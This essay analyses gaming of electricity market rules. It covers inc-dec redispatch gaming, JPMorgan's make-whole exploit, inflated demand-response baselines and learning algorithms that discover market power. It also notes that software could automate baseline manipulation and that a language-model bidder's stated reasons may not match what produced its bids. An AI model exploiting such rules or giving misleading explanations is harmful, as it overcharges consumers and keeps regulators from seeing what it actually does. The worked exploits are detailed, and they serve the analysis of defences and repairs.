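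To see how this affects bids, suppose the line from west to east can carry 80 MW and a small generator E is added in the east, with 10 MW of capacity and a cost of 30 euros per MWh. If every generator bids its cost, the zonal auction schedules 60 MW from A, 10 MW from E and 30 MW from B, at a price of 40 euros per MWh. The west would then send 90 MW over the line, 10 MW more than it can carry. The operator therefore has B produce 10 MW less, for which B pays back the 40 euros per MWh it saves, and buys 10 MW from C at 70 euros per MWh. Redispatch costs the operator 300 euros per hour, and E makes a profit of 100 euros per hour.

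Now suppose E expects this and bids above 40 in the auction. B takes E's place, so the west would send 100 MW and the operator needs 20 MW from the east. E supplies 10 MW and C supplies the other 10. C's offer sets the redispatch price at 70, so E earns 400 euros instead of 100.

The same plants produce the same amounts as before, but redispatch now costs 600 euros, and the extra 300 euros go to E. E has no market power in either market, since the auction price is 40 with or without E and C sets the price in redispatch. Hirth and Schlecht accordingly blame "inconsistent power market design (not market power)" in the subtitle of their 2019 version.

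Plants in an area with too much power do the opposite. Suppose that on a windy day the operator lets western plants buy their way out of their schedules for 10 euros per MWh, because the marginal plants save no more than that by shutting down. A plant with a cost of 55 euros per MWh can bid 5 in the auction, sell at 40 and buy its way out at 10. It earns 30 euros per MWh without starting up. Traders call the two strategies together the increase-decrease (inc-dec) game.

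Hirth and Schlecht modelled a zonal wholesale market followed by a local redispatch market. They found that the game worsens congestion and gives plant owners windfall profits, according to the Hertie School's *Study: EU proposal on overloaded power lines would invite gaming*. They also looked at markets where the game had caused problems, including California's zonal market. Regulators there and elsewhere usually changed the market design eventually or intervened directly.

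By pricing itself out of the auction, E risks losing its 100 euros if the line turns out to have room. It makes 400 euros if the line is full, so staying out is the better bet whenever E thinks congestion is more than 25 per cent likely. The same lines tend to fill up in the same weather, so a forecasting program could probably identify many days when the likelihood is above that threshold.

Locational pricing removes the gap between the two markets, since E would receive 70 euros in the auction itself. Paying only costs in redispatch also works in the example, because E would get 30 euros for power that costs it 30 and would therefore prefer the auction. But the operator has to know the cost, which is hard to determine for a battery or a factory that could reduce its demand. These are the participants that supporters of redispatch markets most want to attract.

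Other repairs keep zonal prices and are meant to weaken the incentive. Holmberg (2024), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, examines local network tariffs, regulated offers and compensation, separate bids for each generating unit, and a rule that admits only flexible plants to the real-time market. A tariff of 30 euros per MWh on production in the west would close the gap in the example, but the right tariff changes with the congestion. Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues, in *Analysis of a capacity-based redispatch mechanism*, studied a payment for being available for redispatch, rather than for being called on, and concluded that it falls short of its purpose. Participants can presumably still change their plans to have something to offer.

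### Losing trades that pay off elsewhere

A participant may also hold a financial contract whose value depends on an electricity price. US markets sell congestion rights, which pay the holder the price difference between two points. They also allow virtual trades, in which a trader with no plant or customers buys power in the day-ahead market and sells the same amount back in real time.

Suppose buyers in the east need only 75 MW, and A and B in the west supply all of it at 40 euros. The line has 5 MW to spare, so the price is the same on both sides. A trader buys 6 MW of virtual demand in the east. The day-ahead schedule now needs 81 MW there, the line fills up at 80, and C has to supply the last megawatt at 70 euros. The trader pays 70 and sells back at 40 in real time, when the virtual demand has vanished, so it loses 180 euros. If it also holds congestion rights for 50 MW on the line,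 it receives 1,500 euros from them. The real buyers in the east pay 2,250 euros more than they would have without the virtual demand.

Each megawatt of virtual demand loses 30 euros and each megawatt of rights gains 30, so the trade is profitable whenever the trader holds rights for more than 6 MW. Viewed alone, the virtual trades look like a bad investment, so a monitor has to see both positions to recognise the strategy.

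FERC has pursued several cases of this kind. Its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014) settled an investigation of the commodity trader Louis Dreyfus over its virtual trades and congestion rights in the Midwest. In 2013 FERC fined the British bank Barclays $435 million, alleging that it had traded electricity at a loss in the western United States to move index prices on which its larger financial positions depended. Barclays contested the penalty and settled in 2017 for $105 million. FERC's *Market Manipulation*, a list of its cases, includes a similar accusation against BP over natural gas, for which FERC initially proposed a $28 million penalty. That case began in 2013 and ended with the *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2023).

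A market rule can address some cross-market manipulation faster than a court can. PJM, for example, takes back the profit on a congestion right if the holder's own virtual trades widened the price difference. Such a rule works best when the operator administers both products. If the financial contract trades on an outside exchange or privately between two companies, the operator may not know it exists.

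### The JPMorgan case

California's switch to locational prices on 1 April 2009 reduced the opportunities for congestion gaming, but the new market started with a faulty cost guarantee. Such guarantees exist because a gas plant can't run below a certain minimum output, and the grid operator may need it in hours when the price doesn't cover its costs. US operators cover a scheduled plant's shortfall with a make-whole payment. They don't know the plant's true costs, so they calculate the shortfall from its bids. In 2010 California allowed plants to bid up to twice their estimated cost of running at minimum output.

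FERC's 2013 order describes how J.P. Morgan Ventures Energy Corporation used this rule. The company controlled several old gas plants, including two units at Huntington Beach that cost about $45 per MWh to run at minimum output. Day-ahead prices averaged only $30 to $35. The company tried various bidding strategies in the first eight months of 2010, but the operator rarely scheduled the units and they lost money.

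In September it found one that worked. For one unit it asked $8,199 an hour for the minimum output of 91 MW, or about $90 per MWh, which was the highest price allowed. For the next 134 MW it bid minus $30 per MWh, the lowest price allowed. Averaged over all 225 MW, the unit seemed to cost less than $19 per MWh, so the market software scheduled it. In the real-time market the company then bid to buy back the upper 134 MW at slightly more than the expected price. The operator often accepted, so the unit ran at its minimum.

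The buyback also exposed the fault in California's formula, which included a factor measuring the share of its scheduled energy above the minimum that a plant had delivered. A full buyback reduced this factor to zero. The negative bids then no longer reduced the payment by much, and the company could keep its market revenue as well as the full $8,199. The table shows an illustrative hour with a price of $32 in both markets and a production cost of $45 per MWh at every output level.

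| | Unit delivers all 225 MWh | Unit buys back 134 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Market revenue after buyback | $7,200 | $2,912 |
| Make-whole payment | $0 | $8,199 |
| Production cost | $10,125 | $4,095 |
| Profit | −$2,925 | $7,016 |

With a correct formula, the operator would have subtracted the market revenue and paid $5,287. The company would still have made $4,104 in that hour, because it could bid twice its cost. The generous limit on bids therefore accounts for more of the profit in this example than the faulty formula does.

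The actual results look similar. On 22 September 2010 one unit earned $71,962 in the market and spent $106,567 on gas and other operating costs. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382. From September to March the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in make-whole payments. An internal spreadsheet projected profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018 if the company could keep bidding this way with all its Californian plants.

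FERC's investigators counted 12 strategies in California and the Midwest. Several relied on the physical limits of power plants, which the market software has to account for. In one, the company bid minus $30 for the last hours of a day, so its plant was running at midnight, and then bid $999 for the first two hours of the next day. A large plant can't stop instantly, so the software kept scheduling power from the unit while it slowed down, and the company received $999 when the market price was about $12.

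Some attempts failed. In the Midwest the company raised a plant's stated minimum running time from four hours to 20 after the operator had scheduled it. The change would have brought in about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas, but an employee of the operator stepped in. On another day the Midwestern operator's software did not grant a make-whole payment to a plant that was moving between alternating high and low bids, and the company lost $139,000. That is a small amount to lose in learning how a rule works, compared with what a successful strategy could earn.

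The company agreed in July 2013 to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in alleged profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that it had broken the law. JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices* notes that the bids appeared to follow the market rules. Whether bids that follow the rules can still be fraudulent is a question for anti-manipulation law.

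Repairing the rules took several attempts. California's operator filed a correction to its formula in March 2011, six months after JPMorgan first used the strategy. The company's other bids prompted four more filings in California and the Midwest. Four of the five were emergency filings, in which the operators asked for the new rule to apply from the day of filing. JPMorgan began ten of its 12 strategies while the investigation was under way. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) reports that FERC let California recalculate payments back to April 2009, which was expected to recover about $52 million from JPMorgan and other sellers. The faulty formula had been in use for well over a year before JPMorgan's strategy, and some sellers may have been overpaid without trying to be. California has since lowered the limit for minimum-output bids to 125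 per cent of estimated cost, which addresses the larger source of profit in the example.

### An offer of balancing power in Austria

A grid operator that needs balancing power within minutes has to buy whatever is on offer. In November 2026, *Millionenbetrug an österreichischer Strombörse* (Groll, 2026) reported on an incident two years earlier, when the Austrian operator APG had too much electricity on its network. APG needed plants to reduce output or batteries to charge, but it ran short of offers, and the last one available cost 15,000 euros per MWh. Because balancing power in Austria has a uniform price, every other accepted provider received that price too. The incident cost APG about 5 million euros more than usual, an amount that pays for only about 330 MWh at that price.

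APG passed the case to the regulator, E-Control, which alleges that the company behind the last offer submitted it with abusive intent and that the flexibility it described did not exist. Foreign operators had to provide the balancing instead. E-Control also found that the company had violated registration duties and imposed a penalty of 200,000 euros. Neither E-Control nor APG has named the company. The penalty is not yet final, so the allegation of abusive intent may not survive an appeal.

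If E-Control is right, the company misreported its capability, which is as much a part of a truthful bid as its cost. Under uniform pricing, a single fictitious offer can be very expensive because it sets the price for all the real ones. Electricity customers paid the 5 million euros through their network charges. The penalty is 4 per cent of the extra cost, which seems low, but it is difficult to say whether it would deter anyone because the company's profit is unknown. Operators can guard against fictitious offers by testing whether a provider can deliver before accepting its offers, and by leaving undelivered offers out of the price calculation.

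### Inflated baselines

A programme that pays people to use less power has to estimate how much they would have used otherwise. NESO, Britain's system operator, defines this baseline as what a household or device would have consumed in each half hour if nobody had requested a change. This can't be metered, so most programmes calculate it from past use, which the customer controls.

Suppose a household normally uses 2 kWh between six and seven in the evening and cuts this to 1 kWh when the operator asks. The programme pays it for the 1 kWh reduction. If the household first raises its use to 3 kWh on the evenings that set its baseline, and then cuts to 1 kWh when asked, the programme pays it for 2 kWh. The payment doubles, but the grid gets no more relief than before and has to supply an extra kilowatt-hour on each baseline evening.

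Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the programme calculates the average. With a ten-day average, the household must use 10 extra kWh to raise its baseline by 1 kWh, which costs £3 at 30 pence per kWh. If the programme pays £3 per kWh, the household breaks even on the first event and profits if a second follows soon after. A home battery can store each evening's extra kWh and return 0.9 kWh at night, replacing power that costs 20 pence per kWh. This cuts the cost per evening from 30 pence to 12, so the household is £1.80 ahead after one event.

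British households found a quicker method in the winter of 2022–23. The Demand Flexibility Service set each customer's baseline at their average use on the previous ten weekdays, adjusted for consumption in the three hours before an event. The adjustment was probably meant to account for cold days and changes of routine. Utility Week's *Demand Flexibility Service was vulnerable to 'gaming'* (2023) found that customers ran ovens, heaters and car chargers during those three hours and shared the method on internet forums. One claimed to spend £45 on electricity per event and receive £220. That customer had two electric cars, a battery and a heat pump, so the figure is exceptional as well as unverified, but many others reported earning tens of pounds instead of a few. NESO later removed the adjustment.

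Companies have done the same on a larger scale. The Rumford paper mill in Maine normally generated much of its own electricity, and in 2007 it joined a New England programme that paid large consumers for drawing less from the grid. According to FERC, the mill turned down its own generator while the operator was measuring its baseline, so it bought more power than usual. It then returned to normal operation and collected payments for the difference. Days with accepted reductions did not count towards the baseline, so the mill could keep the inflated baseline by offering a reduction almost every day. In 2013 it agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million in a settlement. FERC lists the case among those in which at least some of the manipulation broke no specific market rule.

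Software could make baseline manipulation routine. Lucy Yu, the British government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, warns about it in her independent review, *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2026), published on 8 September. *英国拉响警报* (Phoenix AI Research Institute, 2026), a Chinese news article that draws on Bloomberg's coverage, summarises the warning. If the operator usually asks for reductions at seven in the evening, an algorithm can make heat pumps or home batteries use more power at that hour on earlier days. The review notes that people already manipulate markets but that AI can do so quickly, continuously and on a large scale. The article names no company that has done this and gives no amount, so the example is better evidence of how the exploit would work than of how common it is.

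### Self-declared baselines in Britain

In November 2024 Britain opened its wholesale market to aggregators, companies that combine the flexibility of many customers, and *All about that baseline* (Grimwood, 2026) describes the resulting problems. The standard baseline is again an average of ten earlier weekdays, but aggregators may declare one calculated by their own method without prior approval. An aggregator could, for example, count a plugged-in electric car as saving power all evening when it would have needed only two hours of charging.

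A separate payment adds to this incentive. When an aggregator sells a customer's unused power, the customer's electricity supplier has already bought that power and can't bill for it. All suppliers pay into a fund that compensates the customer's supplier, so the aggregator doesn't bear the cost. Claims on the fund rose from about £670,000 in September 2025 to almost £5.6 million in February 2026. Most of the rise had little to do with household flexibility. One supplier, SEFE Energy, accounted for £14.3 million of the £18.9 million claimed over the period. The aggregator Axle Energy traced most of the rise to a few large generators, probably gas-fired, selling through the new route. The regulator, Ofgem, approved Axle's proposal to exclude large generators, and the change took effect in August 2026.

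Axle's own baselines then attracted criticism. An unnamed industry source told Grimwood that in the first two weeks of July the company's sites had a combined baseline of 35.6 GWh but used only 11.8 GWh. This would mean customers had cut their use by two thirds for a fortnight. At two other aggregators, metered use was only slightly below the baseline. Axle replied that some of its sites have their own generation and storage, which reduces what they draw from the grid. The totals can't settle the dispute because they don't show whether sites ran their generators only when Axle asked, which would be a real reduction in demand, or ran them every day anyway.

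The standard method can also be manipulated. The consultant Elizabeth Allkins told Grimwood that an aggregator could arrange trivial events on days when its customers use little power. The baseline average excludes days with events, so only days with high use would remain. Rumford's baseline stayed high for a similar reason. An aggregator could also choose customers whose baselines happen to be too high. If half of all baselines are 0.5 kWh too high and half are 0.5 kWh too low, the errors cancel out over a large group, but an aggregator that enrols only the first half is paid for 0.5 kWh per customer even if no customer changes their behaviour. Software that can read meter data could easily select these customers.

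### Repairs for baselines

With a control group, a customer's payment no longer depends on its past use. The operator randomly leaves some enrolled customers out of each event and uses their average consumption as the baseline for the rest. A household therefore can't raise its own baseline by using extra power on earlier days. The baseline's random error shrinks as the control group grows. If individual use varies by about 1.5 kWh around the average, a control group of 400 gives a baseline with a typical error of 0.075 kWh.

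NESO made this kind of comparison in a British household trial and found that electricity use outside the events stayed much the same across groups with different incentives. This suggests that participants were not inflating their use beforehand on a large scale, though NESO cautions that small changes may have escaped detection. Control groups work less well for a steel mill, because there are too few similar mills to compare it with. They can also fail if one aggregator controls devices in both groups, since it could raise consumption in the control group. To prevent this, the operator would have to keep the assignment secret until the event or use another company's customers for comparison.

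Penalties offer a way to use self-declared baselines. Suppose that the operator calls events at random on a share *p* of evenings and pays *v* for each kilowatt-hour below the declared baseline. On all other evenings, participants pay a penalty *f* for each kilowatt-hour by which their use differs from the declaration. Overstating the baseline by 1 kWh brings in *pv* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*f*, so honesty is the better choice if

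(1 − *p*)*f* ≥ *pv*.

With a payment of £3 per kWh and an event on one evening in ten, a penalty of 34 pence is enough to deter a household from overstating its baseline by a kilowatt-hour. But the household can avoid the penalty by actually using the extra kilowatt-hour on the other evenings. At 30 pence per kWh, this costs an average of 27 pence per evening, slightly less than the 30 pence it gains by overstating. Raising the penalty wouldn't help, because the household never pays it, while honest customers whose plans change would pay more. With the battery from the earlier example, the average cost drops to about 11 pence, and the payment would have to fall to £1.08 per kWh to remove the owner's incentive to overstate.

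Another option is to have customers buy their baseline in advance, so that nobody has to estimate it. A customer that buys 2 kWh in advance and uses only 1 can sell the other back at the current price. It gains nothing by claiming that it needs 3 kWh, because it would have to pay for all three. This suits large consumers and aggregators that buy their own power. It is harder to offer to households on fixed tariffs, which pay only for what they use.

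### What makes a rule exploitable

All these strategies share a structure that a short formula can express. Let *m*(*x*) be a participant's profit in a market when it behaves in way *x*. A second payment pays *k* for each unit of some quantity *z*(*x*), such as relieved congestion, guaranteed cost or reduced demand. The participant's total profit is

Π(*x*) = *m*(*x*) + *k* · *z*(*x*).

If the market is incentive compatible on its own, *m* is highest at the truthful choice *c*. When profit changes smoothly, its slope there is zero, so a small misreport loses almost nothing in that market but still earns *k* · *z*′(*c*) per unit of deviation from the second payment. Some misreporting is therefore profitable unless *k* is zero or the participant can't influence *z*. Real bids often move in steps, so a participant may have to distort its bid heavily before it has any effect, as JPMorgan did.

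Combining two well-designed payments can therefore produce a badly designed market, and checking each payment separately will not reveal the problem. An operator can address this by reducing *k*, as California did when it lowered its limit on minimum-output bids, or by basing the payment on something the participant does not control, as with control groups.

People found every documented exploit described here, and most needed no advanced software. Automation reduces the effort of finding exploits. JPMorgan's traders received one set of results per day from each market and used them to learn how the market software would respond. More than six months passed between their first use of the Huntington Beach strategy and California's correction. In that time, a bidder would receive about 200 results from a daily market and more than 57,000 from a five-minute market. An optimiser that counts only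 energy revenue would miss the guaranteed payment, but a learning bidder rewarded for total profit could discover the payment with no prior information about it.

Human review is also becoming harder. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) reports that the number of balancing instructions from NESO's control room rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000. The government is asking whether market rules will remain robust when AI systems act faster and on a larger scale.

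Scale matters most for households, where the profit from each exploit is small. Few people would plan ten evenings of extra consumption to earn £1.80. A company that controls a million home batteries could do it with one software update and, at £3 per kWh, collect £3 million more per event. If each battery draws an extra kilowatt-hour between six and seven on the evenings before an event, demand rises by 1,000 MW when the grid has the least spare capacity.

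## How a learning bidder finds its strategy

Suppose the owner of generator B in the three-generator example hands the bidding to a program that has never seen the market. B has a cost of 40 euros per MWh and sells 40 MW as long as it bids below C's 70, but the program doesn't know what A and C will bid. It repeats four steps in every auction:

1. It observes the state, which could include forecast demand, fuel prices, recent electricity prices and B's last dispatch.
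2. It chooses a bid.
3. The auction clears, and the program calculates its reward, which is B's profit.
4. It updates its estimate of how well that bid does in that state.

The simplest method, Q-learning, keeps these estimates in a table. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total profit the program expects from now on if it makes bid *a* in state *s* and bids as well as it can afterwards. Kell, Forshaw and McGough (2020), in *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies*, give the standard update:

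*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the profit just earned and *s*′ is the next state. The maximum is the table's highest entry for that state. The step size α determines how far one result moves the estimate, and γ determines the weight given to later profits.

Suppose the table's entry for a bid of 69 euros is 500. B bids 69, sells 40 MWh and earns 1,160 euros. If γ is 0.9 and the best entry for the next state is 600, the result is worth 1,160 + 0.9 × 600 = 1,700, which is 1,200 more than the current entry. With an α of 0.1, the entry rises by a tenth of that difference, to 620. Bids of 40 and 75 earn nothing and a bid of 55 earns 600, so over many auctions the entry for 69 becomes the highest. The program then overbids by 29 euros, although it was given no information about market power.

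To get there, the program has to keep trying bids that look worse. Each time B tries 75 instead of 69, it gives up 1,160 euros. In the simulated neighbourhood market of Lotfi and colleagues, the simple learner needed about 40 daily auctions before it traded reliably. A market that holds an auction every five minutes gets through 40 in less than three and a half hours, but a wholesale bidder has many more situations to learn about.

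The γ term matters more for a battery than for B, because a battery that sells now will be empty in the next state. Suppose the program has learned from experience that the next state is worth 80 euros if the battery still holds a full megawatt-hour and nothing if it is empty. With γ close to 1, the opportunity cost of selling now is about 80 euros, so a sale at 60 euros has a lower value in the table than holding the energy.

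### From a table to a bid curve

A real offer is a curve with several steps. With ten steps and 20 possible prices for each, about 20 million curves are possible if the price never falls from one step to the next. A table would need an entry for every curve in every state, and the program would never try most of them.

A neural network can replace the table and estimate the value of curves the program has not tried. But the program would still have to search all possible curves for the best one before each auction, which is usually too slow. Actor-critic methods avoid this search by using two networks. The critic estimates the profit from a given state and bid, and the program updates it from results much as it would update the table. The actor produces a bid from the state. If the critic estimates a profit of 1,120 euros at a bid of 68 and 1,160 at 69, training adjusts the actor to bid slightly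 higher.

Q-learning with a table provably finds the best bids if the market keeps responding to bids in the same way, the program keeps trying every bid in every state, and α shrinks gradually. Neural networks are more flexible but lack this guarantee. For example, B's profit drops from almost 1,200 euros to zero as its bid passes 70, and a network that smooths over this drop could lead the actor to bid above 70. Kell and colleagues use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which makes training steadier by storing past results and learning from random samples of them.

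*PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of test problems for learning programs, includes a market with five generating companies and 48 auctions a day. Each company sets several segments of its offer. The benchmarks for a learned strategy are truthful bidding, the highest permitted markup and a markup halfway between them. The strategy's place on that scale roughly measures how far the market is from incentive compatibility for that bidder.

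### Solving the auction in advance

In the older two-level models, the bidder solves the operator's market-clearing problem as part of its own problem, so it can calculate how each bid would change its price and output. The usual technique replaces the operator's problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy, which leaves a single problem to solve. B's optimiser would arrive at 69.99 before the first auction, without experimenting. But it would need information on demand, the network and the offers of A and C, whereas the learning program needs only its own results.

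The two-level method gives exact answers when the problem has a convenient mathematical form. It works less well for long sequences of bids and for decisions to switch plants on or off, which may be why learning sometimes does better. Kell and colleagues cite a simulated day-ahead market in which an actor-critic bidder earned about 41 per cent more than a two-level optimiser and 20 per cent more than a Q-learning bidder.

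A battery owner also lacks information about its rivals. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage*, write out the two-level problem for a battery and point out that the owner can't solve it exactly without knowing the costs of the rest of the market. They offer two approximations. One treats the battery as a price-taker. The other, meant for larger batteries, assumes that the price falls by a given amount as the battery sells more.

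Their bids follow from the value of stored energy. If one more megawatt-hour in the battery is worth θ later, *c* is the cost of wear and η is the efficiency of discharging, the battery should offer to sell at

*c* + θ/η.

With a θ of 80 euros, wear of 5 and an efficiency of 0.9, that is about 94 euros. The learning happens in the forecast used to set θ. Forecasting models usually minimise their average error, but a battery earns money from the gap between low and high prices, so a forecast can be good on average and still miss the evening peak. Yi and colleagues therefore train the model by comparing the charging decisions it leads to with those that would have been best in hindsight. On price data from New York, their method earned more than the others they tested. For a price-taking battery, the extra profit comes from a better estimate of its own opportunity cost, which makes its bids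 more truthful.

### When rivals also learn

So far, A and C have always bid their costs. If they are learning too, B's profit can change even when demand and its own bid stay the same. For example, B bids 69 and earns 1,160 euros. The next day, A experiments with a bid of 69.50, so B sells 60 MW instead of 40 and earns 1,770. The day after, A returns to 20, C tries 60, and B sells nothing. B's program can't tell whether a rival changed its bid or market conditions changed, and by the time it has a good estimate of what a bid earns, that estimate may be out of date. This problem is called non-stationarity.

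*Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation* (Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues, 2024) tested how much damage non-stationarity does. The Delft-led team simulated a simple day-ahead market in which each company chose from 30 combinations of price and quantity. The companies trained on 100,000 auctions and explored only during the first half. The team then measured how far each company's profit was from what the company had predicted, and how much more it could have earned by changing its bid while its rivals kept theirs.

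A lone learner predicted its profit accurately and bid well. With three independent learners and no hidden information, the predictions were again almost perfect, but the bids were wrong and the companies earned less than they could have. Each program's table has one entry for each of its own bids, and that entry also depends on what its rivals were doing at the time. A program can settle on a mediocre bid and correctly predict its mediocre profit, with nothing to make it try another bid. The step size of 0.99 may have made this worse, because each entry reflected little more than the result from the last time the program tried that bid, when its rivals may still have been bidding at random.

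Actor-critic learners had the same trouble. A single DDPG bidder found good bids as a monopolist and against a rival that always bid its cost, but two DDPG bidders competing with each other did not. Giving each critic all the companies' bids during training, while each actor still bid without seeing them, greatly reduced the profit they missed. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* (2026) uses the same technique to simulate generators for network planning.

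Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a critic that sees all bids will learn the correct profit for every combination of them. They take this as a guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, which seems too strong, because companies that know every payoff can still keep reacting to each other without ever reaching one. A real company also can't see its rivals' bids when they are made, so it would have to train against simulated rivals or bids published later.

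In a version of the simulation where two companies could choose any price and quantity, the independent learners earned more than those with better-informed critics. The extra profit came from poor learning, but a regulator could mistake it for market power. Poor learning may also explain the results of experiments in which several learners sustain high prices.

### Learned market power in a model of Britain

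Kell and colleagues' 2020 experiment avoids this difficulty by letting only one bidder learn. Their simulation, ElecSim, contained 60 generating companies and 1,085 power plants, and used 2018 data for the United Kingdom, with eight representative days in place of the full year. In each run, one company or group of companies used DDPG to set its bids, and all the others bid their costs. The algorithm's inputs were the hour, demand, the clearing price, and the prices of gas, coal and carbon. Across the 12 versions of the experiment, the learning bidder ranged from a company with 2,700 MW of capacity to a group of six that bid as one and had 46,900 MW.

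The first runs allowed bids of up to £600 per MWh. Kell and colleagues found that prices began to rise, by about 25 per cent, once the learner controlled more than roughly 10,000 MW, or 11 per cent of capacity. Beyond about 35 per cent of capacity, prices jumped to between £170 and £220, compared with £70 to £100 in runs with smaller learners. The largest learner mostly bid either £600 or zero. The zero bids ensured that some plants sold power, and the £600 bids raised the price those plants received.

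A cap of £150, about twice the average price in 2018, removed the effect. Prices then stayed between about £60 and £80 however much capacity the learner had. When the team varied the cap for the largest group, prices rose significantly only when the cap was above £190. In a real market, a cap this low might prevent the most expensive plants from covering their costs when fuel prices rise.

The thresholds are imprecise because no version had a learner between 8,700 and 14,800 MW, or between 23,400 and 31,800 MW, and each threshold could lie anywhere in its gap. The paper also describes prices as stable below 35 per cent in one place and as rising from 11 per cent in another.

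The choice of reward is a bigger problem. Kell and colleagues rewarded the program with the average market price instead of the company's profit. A price reward doesn't properly count the margin a company loses when its plants stand idle, though they argue that price and profit are closely related. That may be why the smallest company bid £600 even more often than the largest group. The experiment is good evidence that a program can learn to raise prices without knowing its rivals' costs or bids, but weaker evidence about how much capacity a profit-seeking company would need to do so. Kell and colleagues also assumed collusion in the large groups by having a single program set all their bids.

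### The cost of unskilled bidding in Texas

Evidence from human traders suggests that better bidding can also lower costs. Texas opened a balancing market in 2001, in which companies offered to produce more or less than they had scheduled the day before. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) uses data on individual companies' bids and costs in this market to calculate each company's most profitable bid and compare it with the actual one.

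The largest sellers came fairly close to the most profitable bid. Many smaller companies bid as if they didn't want to trade. One of them, Guadalupe, had a running unit that could raise or lower its output at a cost of $28 per MWh. It offered no extra power until the price reached $33, and no reduction until the price fell to $11. The operator called on companies outside the six best performers in 31 per cent of auctions, although they could have profited in 89 per cent.

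This raised the system's costs because more expensive plants ran instead. Balancing cost an average of $29,874 an hour, 27 per cent more than the $23,571 it would have cost if everyone had bid truthfully. The six companies that Hortaçsu and Puller classed as strategic accounted for $1,203 of the difference. The other $5,100, or 81 per cent, came from companies that bid too cautiously to be useful. These figures cover only 62 of the 220 periods studied, mostly from the market's first six months, when companies were probably least experienced.

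The companies improved slowly, gaining roughly 10 percentage points of their potential profit a year. One market participant estimated that even a simple trading desk would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. For a small company, that could be more than it would earn from better bids.

In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) returned to the same market in its second year and found little further learning. They modelled companies as differing in how many steps ahead they reason. The least sophisticated companies ignore their rivals, those at the next level respond to rivals of that kind, and so on. Company size best predicted sophistication, and having staff with a degree in economics, business or finance also helped. When a nuclear plant went out of service for two months in 2002, the three largest companies adjusted their bids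 to the weaker competition, but the three smallest did not.

If the six smallest companies had bid with the sophistication of the median company, production costs would have been 7 per cent lower when the system needed extra power and 18 per cent lower when it had too much. Software could provide that skill without a trading desk for every plant. A small company's most profitable bid is close to its true cost, so a competent program would make its bids more truthful, but the same program would help a large company make better use of its market power.

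Who controls the software therefore matters. Hortaçsu and colleagues also simulated mergers of bidding operations, which they say could equally represent one company handing its bidding to another.

| Companies that bid together | Change in cost when more power is needed | Change in cost when less is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest | −2.6% | −6.5% |
| Median and largest | +10.3% | +10.4% |
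| Two largest | +18.4% | +48.7% |

A small plant that buys its own bidding program gains skill without adding to anyone's market power. If one provider bids jointly for several sizeable companies, the loss of competition could outweigh the gain in skill. These estimates come from a market that handled only 2 to 5 per cent of the electricity in Texas more than 20 years ago, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

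### Results on real prices

Most recent tests run a single bidder against historical prices. *MARS-DA* (Chen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) does this for a hypothetical 100 MW gas plant in PJM. The program sets each hour what share of the plant's capacity to sell a day ahead, and the rest sells at the real-time price. One sub-program specialises in day-ahead sales, another specialises in real-time sales, and a third program learns how to mix them. Training used prices from 2018 to 2021. In the table, drawdown is the largest fall in accumulated returns from a previous peak.

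| Method | Return, 2022 | Drawdown, 2022 | Return, Sept 2024–Sept 2025 | Drawdown, Sept 2024–Sept 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-DA | $60.1m | 2.8% | $4.45m | 8.1% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | $67.6m | 6.8% | $1.46m | 60.2% |
| Risk-averse reinforcement learning | $61.5m | 4.0% | $2.86m | 55.9% |
| Rolling optimiser | $60.7m | 36.8% | $1.15m | 61.6% |

Learning clearly helped in the second test, when the market had changed since training. However, the optimiser was a weak baseline because it forecast prices with a 24-hour average. MARS-DA's reward subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the profit, to discourage risky bids. With the published constants and profit in dollars, the reward is highest at a profit of $2 an hour, which is surely too low to be intended for a 100 MW plant. The constants may be misprinted, or profit may be measured in other units. If not, the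 penalty could explain why MARS-DA earned less than every other method in 2022.

For batteries, much of the gain seems to come from speed and good forecasts. *High-frequency intraday trading for battery storages* (2025) tests a method called rolling intrinsic on Germany's continuous intraday market in 2021. The method repeatedly calculates the best schedule at current prices and trades whenever a new schedule beats the old one. Recalculating at least every second earned substantially more than recalculating every few minutes. Tuning a penalty on rarely traded products, the only part of the strategy the program learned from data, also raised earnings substantially. Kell and colleagues cite an earlier reinforcement-learning trader that beat rolling intrinsic by 4.2 per cent a day.

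Historical prices don't react to the bidder, so a program trained on them can't learn that its bids could move the price. Tests on this data measure forecasting, timing and risk management, but they can't show whether the program would misreport in a live market. The assumption that bids don't affect prices also becomes less realistic as batteries grow. In *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026), which uses data from 2023 and 2024, a one-hour battery of 10 MWh with perfect foresight earned about €247,000 per MWh of capacity over the two years. A 100 MWh battery earned €204,000 per MWh, presumably because it ran out of good offers to trade against.

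Language-model bidders learn differently. Lotfi and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini its role as buyer or seller, the range of sensible prices, and its last ten bids and results, then asked for a bid with a short explanation. The model itself never changed, so all it learned about the market was in those ten rounds of text. This helps explain why it could bid sensibly from the first auction and adapt quickly when conditions changed. A regulator can't necessarily rely on the explanations, because a language model's stated reason may not be what produced the bid.

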